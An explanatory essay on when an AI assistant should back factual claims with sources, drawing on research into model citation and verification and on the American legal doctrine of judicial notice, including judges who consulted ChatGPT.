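# When an AI assistant should assert a claim and when it should back it with evidence

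## What it means to assert a claim or to back it with evidence

A factual answer from an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude usually contains several claims. For each one, the assistant can either make a bare assertion, with no source, quotation or argument attached, or back the claim with evidence the reader can inspect, usually a link to a web page.

People also choose between asserting a claim and backing it with evidence when they write an encyclopedia article, testify in court or tell a friend when a shop closes, and each setting has customs about how much proof to offer. The companies that make AI assistants have not agreed on a custom for assistants. Amani, Lee and colleagues sent the same 1,000 messages from real users to models from four companies and let each model decide whether to search the web (*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat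 searched in response to 140 of them, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched in response to 825.

### Memory, search and the choices open to an assistant

The language model inside an assistant learns by predicting the next word across a very large body of text, and it picks up facts along the way. Its memory is whatever it can state from its trained weights (the numbers that training adjusts) without looking anything up, which research papers call parametric knowledge. *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (2026), a jigsaw puzzle with explanatory cards for the general public, explains that the model produces answers from probabilities and doesn't look them up in stored texts, as the word "memory" might suggest. Web search is a separate tool that fetches pages for the model to read before it replies, and their contents may not match what the model would have produced on its own.

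Memory also has a limited size. Li (2026) explains why in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, using the example of a town's founding year, which nobody can work out from other facts. Even if a model can guess that the year falls between 1500 and 2025, about 500 possibilities remain, so it must store log₂(500), or roughly 9 bits, to pick out the right one. Earlier research estimates that a network can hold 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per weight. So a model retains what its training text repeated often and loses much of the rest. The rarer a concept is in the training text, the more likely a model is to invent facts about it, according to the summary of earlier studies in *PhantomBench* (2026).

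Faced with a particular claim, then, an assistant can do any of these things, and can combine some of them:

- assert it bare;
- hedge it ("I think", "about 7 million");
- search before answering;
- cite a source;
- decline, by admitting ignorance or by leaving the detail out.

Hedging helps the reader only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that the confidence it expresses matches how often its claims are true.

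OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, covers most of this list. A model that lacks confidence should use a tool, hedge, or explain that it can't answer confidently, and it should drop an uncertain detail that the answer doesn't need. OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. The ranking doesn't take evidence into account, so a right answer ranks the same with or without a source, although only the sourced answer gives the reader a way to check it.

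### Searching corrects the model, citing equips the reader

For an assistant, looking something up and giving a source are separate acts with different purposes, though in everyday speech they are nearly the same.

Searching may correct a model's errors. Amani and colleagues reran the messages for which each model had chosen to search, this time with search switched off, and had an AI judge score both sets of answers for factuality on a five-point scale. GPT-5.3-chat scored 3.50 with search and 2.81 without. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 3.29 with search and 3.41 without, so searching does not seem to have improved its answers on this measure. The judge agreed with human raters to within one point only 67 to 77 percent of the time, so small gaps deserve little weight. When a search does fix an error, the reader benefits even if she never learns that the model searched.

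A source supports a claim if its content entails the claim or clearly backs it. Citing the source lets readers check whether it does, but only if they open the page. *Web search in Latin America* (2026), a comparison of assistants with search engines, notes that people who get a finished prose answer are less likely to click on links, or even to see which sources went into the answer.

Finding evidence for a claim and citing it are separate acts, and a model can do either without the other. Amani and colleagues found that between 14 and 53 percent of the claims made by ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had support in pages that the search had returned but the answer never cited, so readers couldn't tell that the model had found them. Less often, models cited pages that the search hadn't returned. These made up as much as about 5 percent of the web addresses cited, and the models had presumably produced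 them from memory. Even a cited page may not be where a claim came from, because a model can write a sentence from memory and add a link afterwards.

Some products tie the two acts together. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the company's current documentation for developers, explains that Claude itself decides when to search, and that citations are always on when it does. Claude searches for recent events, current prices and statistics, and details about people or organisations that might have changed. It answers directly on established facts, mathematics and the fundamentals of science. The result is that a decision about what the model needs also settles what the reader gets to check. (The sample answer in the documentation, oddly, is a search for the birth date of the mathematician Claude Shannon, who was born in 1916. Presumably it is there only to show the format.)

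### One answer with six claims

Suppose a teacher is about to spend a year in a small town in Paraguay. She asks an assistant for some basics about the country and the town, and how much paracetamol she can take for a fever. It replies:

> The capital of Paraguay is Asunción, and the country has about 7 million people. The governing party's candidate won the town's mayoral election last month. The previous mayor left office over missing public money. An adult with a fever can take up to 4 grams of paracetamol in 24 hours, which is eight 500-milligram tablets.

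The town and its mayors are fictional. The answer contains six claims, and they have little in common.

Models hardly ever get a capital city wrong, so a link after "Asunción" would tell the teacher very little. Li found wrong answers on fewer than 1 percent of questions about capitals. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) reports that five commercial models, without search, correctly answered 98.5 to 99.5 percent of 200 multiple-choice questions on widely known matters. OpenAI's example of a good answer to a question about the capital of Australia gives "Canberra" in a plain sentence with nothing attached.

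The population is harder, and it is one of OpenAI's examples. In the approved reply, the assistant searches and gives an estimate of 6,972,807 for January 2025, based on United Nations data. The reply that OpenAI marks as a violation also names a source, attributing its figure of 6,109,644 to the 2022 national census. OpenAI objects that this figure is probably out of date, but a gap of some 860,000 people is far too big for two or three years of growth, so the two figures must rest on different ways of counting. The teacher therefore needs a source to know which count she has, as well as to support the number.

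A model's training can't include the result of an election held after that training ended. Pathirage and Srijomkwan also wrote 200 questions about news stories from two days in November 2025, which as far as the researchers could tell was after the models were trained. Without search, the five models got between 19 and 39 percent right, largely because they often chose the option "not enough information". With search, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast reached 83 percent. The assistant therefore has to look up the mayoral result, but whether it also has to show the teacher where it looked is a separate question.

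A mistake about the previous mayor would hurt someone who isn't in the conversation. The teacher loses nothing if the story is false, so she has no particular reason to check it. OpenAI names inaccurate and damaging information about a person as one of the errors it worries about. The assistant could leave the sentence out, since the teacher didn't ask about the man and doesn't need it.

The same passage in OpenAI's rules mentions wrong medication doses. The 4-gram limit is standard, and a model very likely has it right, but an overdose can destroy a liver, and some people need to stay well below the limit. Readers seem to want sources for medical claims more than for other kinds. In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, Ando and Harada (2026) studied cite-worthiness, the degree to which a sentence calls for a source. They showed 402 people pairs of sentences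 from Wikipedia and asked which of the two should have the citation. People chose medical sentences more often than sentences from each of the other seven categories, including 76 percent of the time over vaguely worded ones. Yet on Anthropic's list, a long-settled dose would probably count as an established fact, which Claude answers without searching.

The remaining claim is that eight times 500 milligrams is 4,000 milligrams, or 4 grams. The teacher can check this arithmetic in her head, so citing a web page would not make it more certain.

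No single rule seems right for all six. An assistant that cites everything would attach a link to a multiplication, but if it cites nothing, the teacher has only its word for the dose and for the accusation against the mayor. A rule based on how recently the facts might have changed would require a source for the election and the population but not for the dose, while a rule based on physical harm would require one for the dose but not for the other two.

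### Too little evidence and too much

When an assistant gives too little evidence, readers can't see its errors, because a false claim stated without evidence reads just like a true one. If the model had wrongly given the dose as 6 grams, the sentence would have been just as fluent, and the correct arithmetic after it (twelve tablets) would have made it look more careful.

An assistant that offers too much evidence makes the answer longer and fills it with sources that nobody reads. Drawing on earlier research, Ando and Harada write that too few citations keep users from verifying claims and erode their trust, while too many can lower satisfaction, slow people down and make their decisions less accurate. In the controlled test by Amani and colleagues, answers by Claude Sonnet 4.6 cited about eight web addresses on average. A teacher who opens only one link out of six may well choose the one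 about Asunción and miss a source that matters more.

Pathirage and Srijomkwan point out that searching every time is slow and expensive, and that it can bring irrelevant or poor material into an answer the assistant would have got right from memory.

### Error risk and disputability

People who disagree about where evidence belongs often confuse two properties of a claim. Error risk is the probability that the claim is false if the model states it from memory. Disputability is how likely a reasonable reader is to doubt or challenge the claim, whether or not it is true.

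One of Li's sample questions is when Eliot, a town in York County, Maine, was founded. The answer is 1810. A reader who saw 1794 instead would have no reason to object, because both years are plausible and nobody has a stake in the matter. But Li found that wrong answers to questions about founding years reached 37 to 47 percent, since a model that doesn't admit ignorance can give any plausible year. Li tested many small models along with the large ones, so the leading assistants probably do better than that. Models often failed to recall the year even for famous places. For the most prominent places and institutions in the test, they recalled the name 73 percent of the time and the year only 47 percent. Thousands of texts mention a famous bridge, but few of them give the year it opened.

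Any capable model will correctly say that 0.999…, with the nines repeating forever, equals exactly 1, but many sensible people will refuse to believe it. The risk of error is low and the disputability is high. An argument (a third is 0.333…, and three times that is 0.999…) helps the doubter more than a link does. OpenAI gives a starker example, in which a user thinks the Earth is flat because the horizon looks flat. The approved reply offers evidence the user could observe, such as the hull of a departing ship vanishing before its masts. Whether that user counts as a reasonable doubter is debatable and depends largely on what "reasonable" means.

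A reader also can't tell from how a claim looks whether it is likely to be wrong. OpenAI illustrates this with MD5, a standard calculation that turns any text into a string of 32 characters. A model may give the MD5 string of "hello" directly, because programming tutorials all over the web contain it, but it should send a user who asks for the string of "gremlin" to a proper tool. The two questions have the same form, and both answers look like gibberish.

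Here is a rough placing of the teacher's six claims, on the assumption that the model answers from memory:

| Claim | Error risk | Disputability |
|---|---|---|
| Asunción is the capital | very low | very low |
| About 7 million people | moderate | moderate |
| Result of last month's election | very high | low once the count is official |
| Why the previous mayor left | high | high |
| 4 grams of paracetamol in 24 hours | low | low |
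| Eight tablets make 4 grams | very low | very low |

The claim about the dose is low on both properties, yet it is the one many readers would most want a source for. Neither property measures how much damage an error would do, so that has to be considered separately.

There are four main views of where an assistant should draw the line:

- Every factual claim should carry a source, because a reader can't tell from the outside which bare assertions are false.
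- An assistant should prove only what a reasonable reader could dispute, much as a court takes judicial notice of a fact when it accepts the fact without evidence.
- A reader may take the assistant's word until there is a reason to doubt it, which extends to machines the default trust that some philosophers defend for human testimony (any telling of something by one party to another).
- The evidence should match the risk, growing with the chance that a claim is false and with the harm a mistake would cause, a balance that one can write down as a formal decision rule.

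## The case for sourcing every factual claim

The case for sourcing every factual claim starts from the fact that a model's false claims sound just like its true ones. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* that "users can't trust any given claim a model makes without fact-checking", because models can produce "convincing nonsense". Readers who can't tell which claims are false won't know which ones to ask about, so the assistant should supply evidence for all of them.

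*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) makes the strictest case. It borrows the idea of verifiability from Wikipedia's rules for editors and calls for a source for every statement about the outside world, including those that seem "obvious, trivially true, or 'common sense'". Its example is "The Pope is Catholic", which some readers may not know. The only exemptions are a system's statements about itself and its questions to the user.

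Liu and colleagues also found some evidence that impressions mislead. When people rated answers from four AI search products in early 2023, the answers that seemed more helpful tended to have less accurate citations (a correlation of −0.96). Training on better text doesn't solve the problem either. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which calls for a checked source behind each substantive statement in AI-written science, gives the example of Galactica, a model Meta trained on some 48 million scientific papers and other reference materials. The model still invented authoritative-sounding claims and references, and Meta withdrew the public demonstration soon after releasing it.

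The argument has a gap, because readers can often judge a claim by its subject even though they can't judge it by how it sounds. Many people know, for example, that a model is unlikely to get a capital city wrong. Liu and colleagues would answer that what is obvious to one reader isn't obvious to another. The assistant usually doesn't know which kind of reader it is talking to.

### Verification, accountability and credit

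Two position papers from 2023 made the wider case, at a time when ChatGPT and Google's Bard gave no in-line citations. Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2023) argue in *Who Are All The Stochastic Parrots Imitating?* that models should "name their sources and provide evidence for their assertions", as we often ask students, journalists and scholars to do. They show a Hebrew conversation about the effects of drinking too little water, in which ChatGPT couldn't point to its sources and described itself in general terms.

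Shaier and colleagues propose that a model needn't cite anything when the source is obvious, as in a translation or a summary of a text the user supplied. Otherwise, the model should cite whatever it presents as objective truth, but needn't cite opinions. This test makes no exception for well-known claims, and one of their sample sentences, "The current president is not a penguin", includes a citation.

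Huang and Chang (2023), in *Citation*, compare language models with web search, where every result shows the page it came from. Like Shaier and colleagues, they argue that citations let readers verify a claim and credit authors for their work. They also argue that citations help with accountability, because when a model generates something harmful without a source, it is hard to establish who should be held responsible.

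Accountability is one reason to source the accusation against the previous mayor in the assistant's answer to the teacher. If the assistant names the newspaper that reported the missing money, the teacher knows who made the charge and the mayor knows whom to challenge. But the accusation harms the mayor just as much with a citation, and a company could use the citation to shift blame to the newspaper.

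The argument from credit doesn't depend on the model making mistakes. An astronomer who measured how fast a star spins deserves a mention even if the model reports the figure perfectly, so better models weaken the argument from verification but not this one. Nobody is owed credit, though, for the fact that Asunción is the capital of Paraguay. Huang and Chang agree, and would let a model say without a source that the Earth revolves around the Sun, but would require one for the claim that the fastest-spinning stars can turn more than 600 times per second. They also admit that "common knowledge" is hard to define.

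The situation both papers describe has since changed. Assistants now routinely link to web pages, and research on the subject has grown quickly. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, found 28 relevant papers from 2023 and 96 from 2024. Most of the growth has been in research on citing outside material. Of the 134 papers in their survey, 126 dealt with this and only 25 with citing sources for what a model learned in training (some did both).

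Shaier and colleagues had wanted a model that points to the training text behind its statements. *OLMoTrace* (2025) partly does this. It searches the entire training data of the OLMo models, several trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and shows the user in real time which stretches of an answer appear there word for word. A match suggests where the model may have learned a phrase, but it doesn't mean the phrase is true. A fact that the model learned from many differently worded texts may also produce no match.

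### How early systems did it

OpenAI's WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that could search the web, follow links and save extracts from pages, then write an answer from the extracts. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) had it collect extracts largely to help the people who rated its answers during training. Raters could check a claim against an extract far more easily than they could research the claim themselves. They accepted a claim if a reliable source backed it or if it was common knowledge, so not every claim needed a source.

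Menick and colleagues at DeepMind went further with GopherCite, which attached a word-for-word quotation to each answer so that readers didn't have to search a web page for the evidence. After some initial training, the model quoted perfectly only about 75 percent of the time, so the researchers restricted its quotations to text from the page. Human raters found the best versions' answers both plausible and supported by the quotation for 80 percent of one set of short factual questions and 67 percent of another set that called for explanations. When the system declined to answer the 30 percent of questions it scored lowest, those figures rose to about 90 and 80 percent.

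Researchers also needed a common definition of support. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a standard called "attributable to identified sources". A statement *s* meets it if an ordinary listener would agree that "According to *P*, *s*", where *P* is the cited passage. For example, if the passage says that George Harrison was born on 25 February 1943 and released his first solo album in November 1968, the statement that he was 25 when the album came out passes, because the listener may calculate his age from the dates. Liu and colleagues used this test in their audit.

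### A word-for-word quotation for every claim

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen current models on a strict version of this requirement. They were concerned with clinicians, who seldom have time to open a long guideline and find the relevant sentence. The prompt told each model to answer medical questions in two or three short sentences, follow every clinical claim with a short passage copied exactly from a guideline, and omit any claim it couldn't support this way.

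The researchers had a model write 222 questions from 74 subsections of four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. For each subsection, the model wrote a direct factual question, a case about a particular patient, and a question about how to discuss treatment with a patient. Another model selected the relevant guideline sections once, and all fourteen models received the same selection. These conditions were favorable because the guidelines were known to contain the answers.

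To score an answer, a program removed the quotations and split the rest into sentences. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then picked out the sentences that made a checkable clinical claim. Its instructions were to skip hedges, questions, refusals and "background or common-knowledge framing", but to include a complete statement when in doubt. Even this scoring exempts common knowledge, though the exemption hardly mattered in such short answers, where 658 of Claude Opus 5's 674 sentences counted as claims.

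The program then checked whether each claim had a citation (coverage) and whether each quotation appeared in the cited section (verbatim compliance), ignoring small formatting differences and allowing an ellipsis. The table gives the percentages for ten of the models.

| Model | Claims with a citation | Quotations that match the source | Claims with at least one matching quotation |
|---|---|---|---|
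| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6 | 66.2 | 36.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 69.0 | 56.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 66.1 | 78.8 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 100.0 | 94.5 | 96.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 97.4 | 98.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 92.1 | 97.6 | 90.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.0 | 98.9 | 94.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0 | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Only the three small models at the top of the table fell below 90 percent in the last column. Citation placement caused some of their trouble. GPT-4.1 mini tended to group its citations at the end of an answer, but the scoring credited each citation only to the nearest claim before it. When Zhang and colleagues let a citation count for up to three preceding claims, the model's coverage rose from 49.6 to 83.5 percent.

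The better models now quote more accurately with instructions alone than GopherCite did after special training. This greatly weakens the old objection that models can't source every claim, at least when the right documents are available. But an accurate quotation may not fully support the claim it accompanies. Quotations fully supported only 37.1 percent of Claude Opus 5's claims, compared with 78.3 percent of GPT-5 mini's. Those that fell short usually lacked a detail included in the claim.

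An exact quotation doesn't guarantee a right answer. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026), a study of what outsiders can infer from public records, gave four models a firm's entire public record and asked for exact quotations with each answer. Depending on the model, 1 to 30 percent of cited answers included an inexact quotation. Among answers whose quotations were all exact, only 49 to 73 percent were right.

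### Evidence for the evidence

A source is itself a collection of claims, and a sceptical reader can ask what backs those. If every claim needs evidence, so does the evidence, and the demand never ends. (The legal scholar James Bradley Thayer made the general point long before computers: all reasoning assumes something that nobody has proved.)

People who want sources for everything reply that the assistant can stop citing once it reaches a source the reader can open. Nakano and colleagues expected users to follow the references and judge the facts for themselves. Rashkin and colleagues' definition also stops at the source, taking it as given and leaving its quality to be measured separately.

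GopherCite could support an answer with a quotation and still be wrong. Menick and colleagues tested it on questions designed to catch common misconceptions. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Raters judged 59.3 percent of its answers on this test to be plausible and supported, but only 22.2 percent to be truthful and informative. Menick and colleagues doubted that a list of approved sources would help, because even Wikipedia contains errors and no list would cover every claim.

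Some true claims are not stated in any single source. Probably nobody has written that Red Bull does not make people grow wings. To back "No US President was ever an AI researcher" with quotations, an assistant would have to list the occupations of all the presidents. Menick and colleagues suggest letting a model argue from common sense in such cases, and the same goes for the teacher's eight tablets. The rule then becomes that every claim needs a source or an argument, which is more sensible but much looser.

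I think the reply stops the regress, and that a single step of evidence is worth having because someone other than the model wrote the page and the reader can compare it with other pages. But if a reader may accept a page without further proof, it is fair to ask why she may not accept an assistant's word on a subject it hardly ever gets wrong, such as capital cities.

### Sources that bury other sources

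Claude Opus 5 attached 1,065 quotations to its 222 answers, nearly five per answer, and the answers were about three sentences long. Together, the quotations were longer than the claims they were meant to support. Huang and Chang worry that too many citations dilute the important ones, and Shaier and colleagues worry that they make a text harder to read.

The usual remedy is to keep the evidence ready and show it on request. Zhang and colleagues' system puts the quotations behind small numbered markers. *LAQuer* (2025) lets the reader highlight any part of an answer, down to a single word, and then finds the supporting passage in the documents the model used to write it. The reasoning is that readers usually want to check only a few facts, and a designer can't predict which.

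Showing sources only on request makes the page less cluttered, but it leaves the choice of what to check to the reader, who supposedly can't tell which sentences are false. The teacher might well highlight the story about the missing money, but she would have no reason to highlight a wrong founding year that looked plausible. Shaier and colleagues themselves expect that readers won't examine every citation. An assistant could help by marking the claims most likely to be wrong, but then it would have to judge which claims most need evidence, which a rule of sourcing everything was meant to avoid.

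## How courts decide which facts need no proof

For at least seven centuries, courts have been deciding which claims need evidence. A party to a lawsuit normally has to prove its facts with documents and witnesses that the other side can challenge, but a judge can accept some facts without proof by taking judicial notice of them. *Trial by Google* (Bellin and Ferguson, 2014) describes a case from 1302 in which a man sued as John de Wilton replied that his name was John de Willington. The court dismissed the claim against him without asking for proof, because all England knew him as Willington.

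Judicial notice is the most developed application of the view that only claims a reasonable person could dispute need proof. It has a written test, a procedure for objecting and thousands of reported cases, some of which now look foolish.

### The test in Rule 201

American federal courts take judicial notice under Rule 201 of the *Rules of Evidence*, which Congress enacted in 1975. Most states have a similar rule. The fact must be "not subject to reasonable dispute", and it can meet that test in either of two ways:

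- people in the area the court serves generally know it;
- anyone can determine it accurately and readily from "sources whose accuracy cannot reasonably be questioned".

John Henry Wigmore, who wrote a leading treatise on evidence, gave the date of the Declaration of Independence as an example of general knowledge. Few people know the time of sunset on a particular day, but a court can accept it without proof because any almanac is a reliable source for it. Bellin and Ferguson think Rule 201's wording about sources moved authority away from the judge. Under the older practice, a map merely confirmed what the judge already knew about a river, whereas Rule 201 lets a judge who has never heard of the river rely on the map alone.

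Suppose a cyclist sues a driver, and the cyclist's lawyer wants the court to accept that the sun had set before the collision. The judge may take notice of this on her own initiative, and she must do so if the lawyer asks and gives her the information she needs, such as the page from the almanac. The driver's lawyer is entitled to be heard on request, even if the judge has already ruled, on whether notice is proper and on exactly what the court is noticing. He might object, for example, that the almanac gives the sunset for a city 200 miles to the east. The drafting committee's notes on the rule explain that a party may have no warning, partly because judges often take notice of a fact without realising it.

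In a civil case, the judge then instructs the jury to treat the sunset as conclusively established. In a criminal case, she has to tell the jurors that they may accept it but don't have to.

### Facts that fall outside the rule

Rule 201 applies only to adjudicative facts, which are facts about the parties: who did what, where, when, how and with what motive. It does not cover legislative facts, which judges use to decide what the law should be. Kenneth Culp Davis, an administrative law scholar, coined the terms in 1942, and the drafting committee drew heavily on his work.

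The committee illustrates legislative facts with *Hawkins v. United States* (1958), in which the Supreme Court kept an old rule that one spouse could not testify against the other. The Court reasoned that hostile testimony in a criminal case would probably destroy almost any marriage. Nobody had proved this, and many people could reasonably dispute it. Davis argued that judge-made law would stop growing if judges could consider only indisputable facts, and the committee agreed.

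As a result, a court needs evidence to find that a traffic light was red, but it can settle a point of law for the whole country based on an impression about marriage. Davis was strict about the traffic light because he thought the parties must have a chance to answer claims about themselves. An assistant that advises someone to rent a house before buying one also relies on broad generalisations, and Rule 201 gives no guidance on when to back those with evidence.

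The rule also leaves out the background knowledge that people need in order to understand testimony. When a witness to a road accident mentions a "car", the judge and jury assume that she means an automobile, not a railway car, and that it moves under its own power and probably has four wheels with rubber tyres. Davis reckoned that every case involves hundreds or thousands of such facts. Nobody proves them or formally takes notice of them. An assistant's answers also depend on such facts, which go unsourced even under the strictest sourcing policy. For example, Liu and colleagues wanted a source for "The Pope is Catholic", but they didn't ask for one to show that the Pope is a person.

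Common knowledge can decide a case. In 1932, the Illinois Supreme Court refused to take notice that 7956 South Chicago Avenue was in Chicago, so the prosecution had failed to show that the crime happened in the right county. In a later case, a witness who was also testifying in Chicago gave the address as 8900 South Anthony Avenue without naming the city. The prosecution had no more proof than before, but this time the court accepted that people leave out the city when they give a local address.

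### A shortcut or a final answer

Scholars disagreed for decades about what judicial notice was for. Wigmore saw it as a way to save time, labour and expense on matters that people don't usually dispute and that neither party disputes in good faith. Following Thayer, he held that a noticed fact stands only until the opponent contests it with evidence.

Edmund Morgan, a Harvard professor of evidence law, wanted to limit judicial notice to facts that no reasonable person could dispute. He thought notice should settle such a fact because hearing evidence against it would be pointless. In his view, a high probability might justify making the party who doubted a fact produce evidence first, but it didn't justify a judge in declaring the fact true.

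Davis thought judges should take judicial notice of a fact whenever it was convenient, provided the procedure was fair. Like Thayer and Wigmore, he would let the other side offer evidence against a noticed fact.

A dispute from the 1940s about a streetcar's gong shows how these views differ. An appeal court held that the trial judge should have taken judicial notice that the streetcar had a gong, because streetcars generally did. The *Harvard Law Review* objected that a particular streetcar might not. On Wigmore's view, the judge could assume there was a gong and still let a witness testify that it was missing. Morgan would presumably have refused to take notice, though he might have required whoever denied there was a gong to produce some evidence. For Davis, the main question would have been whether both sides had a fair chance to speak. All three would have allowed testimony from a witness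 who had looked at the streetcar.

The drafters of Rule 201 mostly sided with Morgan. They allowed notice only when a fact is beyond reasonable dispute, and they intended that the jury should hear no evidence against it. They gave three reasons:

- The opposite rule would be uneven. A party can persuade the judge to take notice with material that would not be admissible at trial, but an opponent who wanted to persuade the jury otherwise would have to use admissible evidence.
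- Hearing evidence on both sides would defeat the purpose of taking notice.
- It would also change the substance of the law in ways that nobody could foresee.

The committee added that those who favoured allowing contrary evidence had mainly been thinking of legislative facts, which the rule didn't cover. As for fairness, a party who objected could argue the point before the judge.

The committee wanted noticed facts to bind criminal juries too, reasoning that the right to a jury doesn't extend to matters beyond reasonable dispute. The House Judiciary Committee thought that ordering a criminal jury to accept a fact went against the spirit of the Sixth Amendment, which guarantees jury trial, so it restored an earlier draft that left jurors free to reject noticed facts. Rule 201 therefore takes some account of the stakes, but only by treating criminal cases differently from civil ones.

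### Rivers, streets and X-rays

Older courts were more willing to accept a general fact without proof than a precise one. According to Bellin and Ferguson, a judge might accept that a river ran through the district but refuse to accept its exact coordinates, because people knew about the river but not its coordinates. Similarly, Thayer wrote that a court would assume that the Mississippi was navigable but would not assume where it stopped being navigable.

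A judge with a good map could now take notice of the coordinates too, relying on the map instead of general knowledge. So the kind of justification available for a claim depends partly on how detailed the claim is. Li's language models showed a similar gap between the names of famous places and their dates.

General knowledge also depends on where the court sits. In *Varcoe v. Lee* (1919), a California court took judicial notice that part of Mission Street in San Francisco was a business district under the state's motor vehicle law. The court reasoned that probably everyone in the courtroom, from the judge to the witnesses, knew the street perfectly well. Morgan agreed that any ordinary resident would know, but pointed out that a court in an eastern state could not have said the same.

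The judge in San Francisco could rely on what she knew about Mission Street only because her neighbours knew it too. Wigmore said judges could not use information private to their own experience, though he admitted that the line was sometimes hard to draw. A judge who rides a certain bus every morning may know that its brakes are bad, but she can't take judicial notice of that, however sure she is, because she isn't a witness and the parties can't question her about it.

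Courts have sometimes accepted facts as common knowledge that turned out to be wrong. In *Gilbert v. Klar* (1928), a New York court took judicial notice that X-rays posed "little or no danger" in the hands of specialists. Bellin and Ferguson cite the case as a warning that such rulings are only as reliable as the science of their day. In 1855, the Supreme Court of Indiana declared, as a matter of general knowledge, that drinking beer was no more necessarily harmful than lemonade or ice cream.

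The facts accepted in these rulings were undisputed but inaccurate. Keeffe and two co-authors wrote in 1950 that "what is true and what is undisputed are two different things", noting that no lawyer before 1492 would have disputed that the world was flat. Educated Europeans had by then known for many centuries that it was round. The example still supports their point, in a way they can't have intended, because the story about Columbus's time was itself false but widely accepted.

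Morgan worried that a judge might mistake her own limited experience for universal truth, treat a half-truth as the whole truth, or overrate a source. He also worried that these errors would not appear in the written record, so a higher court could not correct them.

### Maps, medical websites and house prices

The internet lets judges check far more facts in a minute than they once could. Bellin and Ferguson begin with a man arrested with 100 grams of cocaine across the street from a school. The penalty is higher within 1,000 feet of a school, and an online map gives the distance as 50 feet. Courts have accepted such measurements. In *Kemp v. Zavaras* (2010), a federal court in Colorado wrote that it could take notice of the driving distance between two points from services such as Google Maps.

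Bellin and Ferguson propose that judges consider a source's knowledge of the subject, independence from relevant bias, and motivation to be accurate, because a list of approved websites would soon be out of date. They also want judges to save a copy of the web pages they consult, since a page can change before an appeal.

Google Maps does well on all three for the distance to the school. Google has measured the streets, has no interest in the defendant, and would lose users if its maps were often wrong. WebMD, a commercial consumer medical site, is harder to judge. It employs people who know medicine and has a reputation to protect, but it sells advertising to drug companies, which matters if the dispute is about a drug. A general page about an illness also can't establish what was wrong with a particular patient.

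The property site Zillow publishes both recorded sale prices and its own estimates of what houses are worth. A court could check a sale price against public records, but an estimate is closer to an expert opinion, and buyers and sellers often dispute estimates. A judge can avoid some of this dispute by narrowing the fact. People can dispute that a house was worth $400,000 on a given date last March, but they may not be able to dispute that Zillow showed an estimate of $400,000 that day. Rashkin and colleagues' test of attribution narrows a statement in the same way by putting "According to *P*" in front of it, where *P* is the source. The narrower claim is easier to establish but less useful to anyone who wants to know what the house was worth.

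Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, was enthusiastic about online research. In *Rowe v. Gibson* (2015), a prisoner with severe acid reflux complained that staff gave him his medicine at the wrong times of day. The lower court had ruled against him without a trial, after a prison doctor stated that the timing didn't matter. Posner looked up the drug on medical websites, including the Mayo Clinic's, found advice to take it shortly before meals, and sent the case back. He described such information as falling somewhere between facts that need a full contest between the parties and facts that a court can accept without proof. His colleague David Hamilton objected that the court was relying on its own research to reverse a decision, and that the parties had had no chance to answer that research.

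Posner was probably right about the medicine, and the prisoner had no lawyer or expert who could have found the same pages for him. But Hamilton's objection applies even if the pages were accurate. Rule 201 entitles the parties to a hearing however good the source is, since they may know something about the case that the source doesn't cover.

### Chatbots in court

Few, if any, courts seem to have taken judicial notice of a chatbot's answer. The nearest case seems to be *Ross v. United States*, a 2025 ruling by the District of Columbia Court of Appeals. Niya Ross had left a dog in a parked car for more than an hour, with the windows open a few inches, on a September day when the temperature reached 98 degrees Fahrenheit. The trial court took judicial notice of a National Weather Service printout of the outside temperature and convicted her of animal cruelty.

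Nobody had measured the temperature inside the car, but the government argued that it was common knowledge that a dog would suffer in such conditions. Two of the three appeal judges disagreed and reversed the conviction. They pointed out that the car seemed to have been in the shade and that an animal control officer had testified that the dog, Cinnamon, looked fine. They accepted that a parked car can become dangerously hot, but the government had to prove what happened to this dog on this occasion. In their view, a court could use common sense to interpret the evidence but not to replace it.

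Judge Deahl, who dissented, thought that most people would need no more evidence. In support, he consulted ChatGPT. Law360's *District Of Columbia Judges Debate AI In Opinion Nixing Animal Cruelty Conviction* (2025) reports that it could distinguish the danger of a hot car from that of leaving a dog outside on a cold day. The majority doubted that ChatGPT was a good proxy for common knowledge, and noted that Deahl had doubts too. They then asked it what a clean, working 2002 Dodge Intrepid would have been worth in 2012. ChatGPT valued it at $3,000 to $5,000, although the court had held in an earlier case that similar evidence did not prove such a car was worth even $1,000.

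The comparison shows why a court can't use a model's confident answer to decide whether a fact needs proof. ChatGPT may still have been right about the car, because a fair estimate can fall short of proof beyond reasonable doubt, especially when nobody knows the mileage.

In 2024, federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in an insurance dispute, as Techdirt's *Judge Experiments With ChatGPT, And It's Not As Crazy As It Sounds* (2024) recounts. That is a more promising use. Courts have always taken notice of what words ordinarily mean, and a model trained on a vast amount of ordinary writing has a better claim to reflect those meanings than to establish how hot a particular car was.

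Bellin and Ferguson's properties support the same conclusion. A chatbot's maker has no stake in most lawsuits and wants its answers to be right, so independence and motivation are often satisfactory. But the chatbot falls short on knowledge, which varies so much from one question to the next that nobody could call the source as a whole beyond reasonable question.

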